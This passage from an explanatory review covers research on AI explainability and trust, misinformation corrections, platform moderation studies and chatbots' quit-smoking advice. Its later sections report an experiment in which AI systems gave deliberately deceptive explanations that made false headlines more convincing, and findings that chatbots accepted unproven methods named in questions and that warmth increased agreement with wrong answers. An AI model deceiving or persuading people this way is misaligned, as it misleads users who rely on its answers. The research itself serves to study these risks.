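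The experiment gives limited support to the distinction between interpretability and explainability. Numeracy scores predicted ratings of interpretability but not of explainability, which fits the distinction, but the two estimates (1.03 and 0.55, with standard errors of about 0.5) are too imprecise to show that they differ. The two ratings correlated at 0.74, so people who said they could make sense of the output tended to say they could explain it too.

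### What the gist tutorial taught

In this experiment, a judgment was "correct" if it agreed with the tool's own metrics. Nobody had independently established whether a campaign was behind any of the links. The gist tutorial taught people how to read those metrics, so it effectively taught them how their answers would be scored. If the metrics were poor indicators of coordination, the tutorial would have made people more consistently wrong.

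This also limits what the result shows about fuzzy-trace theory. People with only the verbatim tutorial could see average values for comparison, but they weren't told that high values were a sign of a campaign. The experiment therefore compares gist with no guidance. To show that gist itself was responsible, the researchers would need another group with an exact rule, such as counting any breakout score above 1 as a sign of coordination.

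The ratings of the ambiguous link suggest a possible drawback of the gist tutorial. The link's rating was close to neutral with the verbatim tutorial alone, which seems a fair response to mixed evidence, and higher with the gist tutorial. Gleaves and Broniatowski see this as consistent with the theory, since people who think in categories would group "possibly" and "definitely" coordinated links together, apart from a link with no signs of coordination. But participants may simply have followed the gist tutorial's instructions. It presented a high breakout score as a warning sign, and the ambiguous link had the highest score. It also described a concentration of 18% as about average, so the definitely coordinated link's 19.51% would not have looked much worse. If most ambiguous links are innocent, a tutorial with this effect would lead to more false accusations.

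The group that received the gist tutorial also received the verbatim one, so it had more to read, and the researchers could not track how long people spent reading. Gleaves and Broniatowski rightly argue that fatigue cannot explain why the people with less to read did worse. But the gist group may have done better because it spent longer on the metrics and read about them twice. An equally long second tutorial without the gist would test this.

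The sample may also be a problem, since participants who reported more experience with data science scored lower on numeracy, with a correlation of −0.56. Gleaves and Broniatowski suggest overconfidence as the explanation, but careless or untruthful answers from paid online workers could produce the same pattern. The researchers propose repeating the study with computer scientists or with journalists who cover misinformation. More links would also help, since the study used only one article for each category.

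The experiment measured discernment (the ability to tell the links apart) rather than trust. Participants did not say whether they would depend on Information Tracer, and they had no chance to reject its output when it was wrong.

### Closer tests of gist

Quan and Chin (2026), in *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, made a more direct comparison at the University of Illinois. In their preliminary study, 54 people chose between two apartments, stocks or medications after revealing facts about them one at a time. Some had an AI assistant that summarised their notes, either as gist or in verbatim detail. The assistant improved accuracy, particularly when facts appeared in random order, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of summary.

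This is weak evidence against the theory. Only 22 people had gist summaries and 15 had verbatim ones, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. The assistant also restated people's notes without adding background knowledge, which was the main thing the Information Tracer tutorial added. That knowledge may have mattered more than how it was presented.

*Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems* (Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned follow-up with medical students and doctors. Participants would decide whether to prescribe antibiotics to hypothetical emergency patients, with a recommendation from one of two simple models. Some would get a verbatim explanation of the model, and others would get a gist from the perspective of computer science or clinical practice. A control group would decide without a model. Across the eight cases,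 the model's recommendation would vary independently of the guidelines and of what a doctor's sense of the gist would suggest. The researchers could then see who follows the model when it is wrong, which would bring the study much closer to measuring calibrated trust.

Broniatowski and colleagues expect people with a weaker grasp of the gist to defer to the model even when its output is incorrect. But they also predict that people will agree with a model more often when it is interpretable and explainable. If they measured interpretability by agreement, they would give a good score to an explanation that led doctors to follow bad advice. Self-ratings would not reveal the mistake, because the researchers note that such ratings cannot show whether someone has misinterpreted the output. They had not yet piloted the study when they presented the plan.

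### Whether explanations raise trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). Designers often assume that people will trust a system more if they can see how it works, but this correlation accounts for just under 4% of the variation in trust. Atf and Lewis call it moderate in some places and weak in others, though it is weak by their own thresholds, which class correlations between 0.1 and 0.3 as weak.

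The results also vary widely between studies. An I² of about 78% means that roughly 78% of this variation reflects real differences rather than sampling error. Given the spread that Atf and Lewis estimate, the true correlation in most settings could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.37. They concentrated on non-generative AI, so the average may not apply to chatbots. They also describe 30 of the 90 studies as using qualitative methods such as interviews, which makes it less clear what the average represents.

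A correlation doesn't show that explanations cause trust, because people who already trust a system may be more inclined to call it explainable. Experiments are better evidence. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) compared people's ratings with and without AI-written explanations of visualisations that show how an AI reaches its decisions. The explanations raised perceived trust by a small to medium amount (standardised effect of 0.39). Trust tended to rise more among people whose sense of understanding rose more. But people can think they understand something when they don't, and *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) covers explanations that themselves mislead.

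Higher trust may be the wrong goal. Atf and Lewis quote Rudin and colleagues' argument that interpretable models can also create distrust, because they "simply allow users to discern whether to trust them". A good explanation would raise trust in correct output and lower it in incorrect output, so average trust might not change. The Information Tracer ratings followed a similar pattern, changing little on average while the gaps between links widened. A weak correlation between explainability and trust is therefore consistent with either useful or useless explanations.

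### Rebuilding trust after AI failures

Broniatowski and Reyna's seed-grant project, which has no results yet, will use the AI Incident Database to study whether explanations fitted to people's worldviews rebuild trust better than technical detail. Fuzzy-trace theory suggests they might, because people judge an event by its gist and in light of their values. If a hiring tool rejected qualified applicants, one person might conclude that it was inaccurate and another that nobody was accountable for it. The TRAILS announcement does not specify the worldviews, but the four in *The epistemologies of trust* are obvious candidates.

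The hypothesis combines two claims, that meaning helps more than technical detail and that it helps most when it fits a person's values. To separate them, the researchers could give some people technical detail, others an explanation that fits their worldview, and others one written for a different worldview, all of similar length. If the fitted explanation restored no more trust than the technical detail, that would count against the whole hypothesis. If it restored more trust than the technical detail but no more than the mismatched explanation, that would suggest that meaning helps but tailoring it does not. The study would need enough participants to make a null result informative, which may be difficult with a seed grant.

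Even a positive result would not show whether people should trust the system again. Atf and Lewis distinguish "trust enforcement", which uses selective information to make people trust a system, from "trust empowerment", which gives them all the relevant information and lets them decide. A fitted explanation could do either. For example, it could tell someone worried about accountability who took responsibility and what changed, or it could just offer reassuring language.

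Suppose trust falls from 70 to 40 on a 100-point scale after a failure, and a fitted explanation brings it back to 65. If this happens whether or not the developer has fixed the fault, the explanation has raised trust without calibrating it. A calibrating explanation would bring trust back to 65 only if the fault had been fixed, and would otherwise leave it near 40. The researchers could test this by including incidents where the fault was fixed and incidents where it wasn't. If a fitted explanation restored trust equally in both, that would be a reason not to use it, even if it worked better than technical detail.

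## Misinformation, chatbot advice and when trust is warranted

The Information Tracer experiment tested whether a clear gist helps people recognise a misinformation campaign. Broniatowski has also studied how false claims pass from person to person. A clear gist can help both a false claim and its correction spread.

### Correcting false articles

*The role of mental representation in sharing misinformation online* (Broniatowski, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) reports four studies based on fuzzy-trace theory. According to the theory, most people value the truth, so they share messages they believe to be true. It also predicts that a message with a simple gist will be more effective.

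George Washington University's *Explaining the Gist of Why Misinformation Is False* (2024), which lists TRAILS among the funders, reports that the first two studies used Facebook data and found that people share articles more often when the text has features that suggest a clear gist. These studies are correlational, so something else about the articles, such as a well-known publisher, could explain part of the link.

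The third study experimentally compared three responses to a false article. One explained in gist form why the article was false, one said only that it was false, and one gave relevant details and let people draw their own conclusions. The gist explanation reduced people's intentions to share misinformation. The fourth study repeated this result and found that the gist explanation also made people less likely to endorse the false claim.

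Anyone correcting a falsehood should briefly explain why it is false. Suppose an article reports that 50 people died in the week after a vaccination drive. A bare correction would call this misleading. A list of facts would give the number of people vaccinated, their ages and the usual death rate. A gist correction would explain that about 50 people in a group of that size and age die in any week, so the deaths are no reason to suspect the vaccine.

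The experiments measured what people intended to share, which may differ from what they actually share. Because false articles also spread better with a clear gist, a clear explanation is not in itself a reason to believe something.

Broniatowski also wants fact-checks to fit users' values. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would replace professional fact-checkers with user-written Community Notes. In George Washington University's *GW Study on Misinformation Earns APA Editor’s Choice Recognition* (2025), he proposed that platforms and fact-checkers give note writers guidance on explaining how a false claim could harm readers or people they care about. The three responses in the experiment differed mainly in how they explained the falsehood, so this advice seems to be based more on the theory than on the results.

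### What Facebook's removals achieved

Platforms can also remove false claims instead of correcting them. Facebook removed one of its largest antivaccine pages in November 2020. In December it announced that it would remove false claims about COVID-19 vaccines and accounts that kept posting them, and in February 2021 it extended the policy to all vaccines. Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues (2023) examined the results in *The efficacy of Facebook’s vaccine misinformation policies and architecture*.

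The researchers followed 216 public pages, where only administrators can post, and 100 public groups, where any member can. By February 2022, Facebook had removed 37 of the 114 antivaccine pages and 28 of the 92 antivaccine groups. It had also removed 12 of the 102 provaccine pages and 3 of the 8 provaccine groups.

To estimate the policy's effect, the researchers projected trends from the year before it and compared them with what happened. They also compared antivaccine pages and groups with provaccine ones. They counted both posts and engagement (likes, shares, comments and other reactions). Engagement matters because Facebook uses it to rank posts in newsfeeds. The table gives each result as a percentage of the projected trend, with its 95% confidence interval.

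| | Antivaccine | Provaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in pages | 49% (45–53%) | 72% (67–76%) |
| Posts in groups | 32% (27–38%) | 115% (92–145%) |
| Engagement in pages | 73% (28–190%) | 78% (69–88%) |
| Engagement in groups | 133% (105–169%) | 109% (97–123%) |

Antivaccine posts fell sharply, but engagement did not clearly fall. The estimated change in engagement for pages is imprecise, with an interval from a 72% decrease to a 90% increase, so the policy could have cut engagement substantially without the study detecting it.

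The remaining content also became worse in some ways. Antivaccine pages devoted more of their posts to alleged severe reactions to COVID-19 vaccines (odds ratio 1.41), and antivaccine groups linked more often to low-credibility websites (odds ratio 1.21). The share of low-credibility links on antivaccine pages did not change overall.

Broniatowski and colleagues blame Facebook's design, which they call a "layered hierarchy". Pages link to one another, pages can run groups, and users' reactions push posts up the newsfeed. Someone who loses one route to antivaccine content can therefore take another. The odds that a post linked to another antivaccine page fell to 30% of the projected trend, but the surviving links still connected the pages in one network. Pages and groups also became less likely to show a possible sign of coordination, posting the same link within 33 seconds of each other.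 But new groups joined in and reconnected parts of the network that the removals had separated.

### Other explanations for the Facebook results

Facebook began the removals just as the first COVID-19 vaccines arrived. Interest in side effects would probably have risen in 2021 whatever Facebook did, and the size of that rise cannot be estimated from the trend before the rollout. If engagement in antivaccine groups would have reached 200% of that trend without the removals, then the removals succeeded in limiting it to 133%.

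The comparison between antivaccine and provaccine groups included only eight provaccine groups, and it solves this problem only if the rollout affected both kinds of group equally. Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Twitter’s inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*, acknowledge that the same type of analysis requires this condition, and they deliberately avoid causal language. They argue that a rise in misinformation would still clearly show that a policy had failed to reduce it relative to the comparison accounts. But that inference requires the same condition, because the rollout could have raised antivaccine activity more than the policy lowered it.

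The evidence against Facebook's design is weaker than the evidence about its policy. The study had no version of Facebook without linked pages and groups for comparison. Strong demand might have made removals ineffective on a differently designed platform too. Broniatowski said "there's demand for this content" in *How Covid misinformation stayed one step ahead of Facebook*, from George Washington University's Institute for Data, Democracy & Politics. His team's explanation requires that people both want the content and can find it. But some users could also have left Facebook to find it, and links to alternative platforms such as Rumble and Gab became more common.

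Any Twitter account could share any other account's posts, so the researchers' theory predicts that removals should work even less well there than on Facebook. In a sample of more than 400 million tweets, Broniatowski and colleagues found that vaccine-sceptical communities' share of the content rose from about 25% before Twitter's policies to about 60% by the end of 2022. This fits the theory, but the two platforms also differed in their users and in how they enforced their rules, which limits the comparison. The most prominent American sceptics, however, produced a smaller share of tweets after the policies began. Earlier work by McCabe and colleagues also gives some evidence that Twitter reduced misinformation when it suddenly removed 70,000 accounts in January 2021.

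### A building code for AI systems

In *A Building Code for Digital Infrastructures*, a TRAILS essay from early 2026, Broniatowski and Joseph Simons extend the argument to AI. They compare social media platforms to casinos, whose layout keeps people gambling, and argue that banning some accounts is like moving the blackjack table further from the entrance.

One proposal is to create "building codes" for large social and AI systems. Companies would disclose how the design of their systems is likely to affect what spreads, and independent inspectors would check these disclosures against standardised data. The aim is to find dangerous designs before they cause harm, without judging individual posts.

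The argument also applies to AI-generated posts, which can spread through the same pages, groups and newsfeeds as other posts. It's less clear how it applies to a chatbot that answers one person at a time. Broniatowski and Simons also write that their research "demonstrates" why access controls are likely to fail, but the Twitter study is worded more cautiously.

The Facebook study counted posts and reactions, and the study of misinformation sharing measured people's belief in false articles and their intentions to share them. Neither measures trust in AI. Engagement isn't a good measure of trust in the posts either, since it includes angry comments.

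### Three chatbots' advice on quitting smoking

In *Assessing the Adherence of ChatGPT Chatbots to Public Health Guidelines*, Abroms, Yousefi and colleagues (2025) examined whether chatbots' answers deserve trust. The team, which included Broniatowski, asked three chatbots 12 questions based on popular Google searches, such as "how do I quit smoking with hypnosis". One chatbot was Sarah, which the World Health Organization had released in April 2024. The team built the other two, BeFreeGPT and BasicGPT. It gave BeFreeGPT US guidelines on quitting smoking and gave BasicGPT no instructions except a length limit.

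Two reviewers independently scored the first 150 words of each answer on nine items, with a third settling disagreements. Six items covered the advice:

- how to handle cravings
- professional counselling
- support from friends and family
- nicotine replacement, such as gum or patches
- other approved medication
- no misinformation

The other three covered communication: clear language, empathy and an attempt to continue the conversation. For the question about quitting while pregnant, the team reversed the scoring of the two medication items.

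The separate scores for advice and communication below are calculated from the study's results for each item.

| | Sarah | BeFreeGPT | BasicGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine items | 72% | 50% | 48% |
| Six advice items | 60% | 47% | 56% |
| Three communication items | 97% | 58% | 33% |
| Answers with misinformation (of 12) | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Much of Sarah's high score came from its manner. It beat BasicGPT by 24 points overall but by only 4 on the advice itself. BeFreeGPT scored lower on advice than BasicGPT, even though it had the guidelines and BasicGPT did not.

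Abroms and colleagues suggest that Sarah did better because it had more detailed instructions. But they also report that it ran on a different model, GPT-4o mini, with a setting that made its answers less random. Either could explain part of the difference.

The most common failure was leaving out useful advice. Only 14% of answers suggested medication other than nicotine replacement, and about half suggested nicotine replacement. This is partly because the chatbots had instructions to keep their replies brief.

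Misinformation appeared in 8 of the 36 answers (22%). All three chatbots recommended gummies, and BeFreeGPT and BasicGPT also endorsed necklaces and hypnosis. These errors suggest that the chatbots tended to accept the method named in the question. Average scores were 70% for the medication question and 37% for the hypnosis question.

The team counted an answer as misinformation if it recommended a method that the guidelines did not approve, even if it stated nothing false. Answers earned credit on the checklist for suggesting something to replace smoking during cravings, such as deep breaths or a distraction for the hands and mind, but suggesting a gummy in place of a cigarette counted as misinformation. The 22% may therefore overstate how often the chatbots made false claims. TRAILS headlined its news item "Anti-Smoking Chatbots Provide Sound Advice—Most of the Time", which is fair for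 misinformation but too favorable given the omissions.

These results are for 2024 models and don't show how current chatbots would do. BeFreeGPT and BasicGPT used a preview version of GPT-4. *ChatGPT-Based Chatbot for Help Quitting Smoking via Text Messaging* describes a successor, BeFreeBot, which the team later built on a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. The team instructed it to ask follow-up questions, which should raise its communication score but wouldn't by itself make the advice more accurate. A fair comparison would ask newer models the same 12 questions several times each, since the original study collected only one answer per question.

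### Why users miss bad answers

Only one of the 36 smoking answers was unclear, so at least seven of the eight that contained misinformation were clear. A smoker could therefore tell almost nothing from an answer's clarity about whether to believe it. Omissions are even harder to notice, because someone who has never heard of a medication can't tell that an answer left it out. The participants in the fault-finding experiment seemed to judge a chatbot by surface cues, so they would have had the same difficulty.

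Explanations can make wrong answers more convincing. Si, Daumé (the director of TRAILS), Boyd-Graber and colleagues studied this in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness, Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2024). According to *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), people who checked claims with a chatbot's help were faster than people who read Wikipedia passages, and about as accurate. But ChatGPT's explanations made people less accurate when its answer was wrong. Chatbots have improved greatly since then, so the finding is weak evidence of how often people now encounter convincing explanations for wrong answers.

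Average accuracy can hide this harm. Suppose people judge 70% of claims correctly by reading sources. With a chatbot, they judge 90% correctly when it is right and 40% when it is wrong. If the chatbot is right 80% of the time, their average rises to 80%, but they do much worse than people who read sources on the 20% of claims it gets wrong. The chatbot would have to be right more than 60% of the time to improve their average.

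*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* reports an experiment on deliberately misleading explanations. 1,192 people in the United States each rated 20 headlines or trivia statements as true or false, saw an AI's verdict and could then change their rating. About half of the verdicts were deceptive. Deceptive explanations strengthened belief in false headlines more than a wrong verdict alone did, and they were more persuasive than honest explanations. People who trusted AI less, or did better on a test of reflective thinking, were not necessarily protected.

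The researchers wrote the explanations with GPT-3, an early language model, and screened them for quality, so the deceptive ones were fairly polished. But at least one of their examples appears to be mislabelled. It treats the statement that a plane's black box is black as true, and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are bright orange. If other trivia items had the same fault, some of the "deceptive" explanations may have persuaded people because they were correct. Such errors would not affect the results for news headlines.

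Some people don't check a chatbot's answers even when they can. Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on three of them. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some always checked the chatbot's answers and others never did. Whether they checked depended mainly on existing attitudes, such as trust in chatbots, and less on the answer itself. Participants earned only £0.10 per question, so they might check more carefully when more is at stake.

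A warm conversational style made people more likely to agree with the chatbot when it was wrong, which is a reason to score communication separately from accuracy. Sarah's empathetic tone might help a smoker keep trying to quit, but it could also make a bad suggestion more persuasive.

People who consulted another AI were more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search were not. Participants chose their own sources, so the second AI may not have caused the improvement. The researchers had also chosen the chatbot's wrong answers in advance, so another AI was not especially likely to repeat them. In ordinary use, two chatbots trained on similar text may make the same mistake, so their agreement would be weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

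### When an answer deserves trust

These studies suggest several conditions for trusting an answer, but the researchers tested only parts of them.

| Condition | What researchers tested | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The question does not assume an unproven method | Abroms and colleagues found better answers about medication than about hypnosis | Asking which methods work best would produce better advice |
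| The reasons support the conclusion | *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* found that people believed illogical explanations less | Teaching people to check the logic would protect them |
| An independent source agrees | Yazan and colleagues found higher accuracy among people who consulted another AI | The second source would not share the first one's errors |
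| The user is not relying on the chatbot's tone | Yazan and colleagues found that warmth increased agreement with wrong answers | Users can learn to ignore tone |
| The current version has done well on similar questions | None of these studies tested this with users | Users would rely on a chatbot more appropriately if they knew its results |

Readers can catch some errors by checking an explanation's logic, even if they know nothing about the subject. In the experiment on deceptive explanations, the AI said a false headline about a Planned Parenthood event called "Abort-a-Palooza" was true because the organisation had announced a bus tour. A reader can see that a bus tour is not evidence of the event without knowing whether the tour took place. But a logical argument based on a false claim would pass the same check, so good reasoning alone doesn't make an answer trustworthy.

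How much checking an answer needs also depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do, although none of these studies varied the potential harm. Advice about medication during pregnancy needs far more checking than a suggestion to take deep breaths during a craving. About 80% of the smoking answers recommended professional counselling, and a smoker who followed that advice could check the rest of the answer with the counsellor.

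In 2025 TRAILS funded a project on language models in disaster recovery, which is so far only a plan. Disaster advice would be a hard test of these conditions because shelter locations and aid deadlines can change within days. A chatbot that was accurate last week may be wrong today, and a second source may be out of date too.
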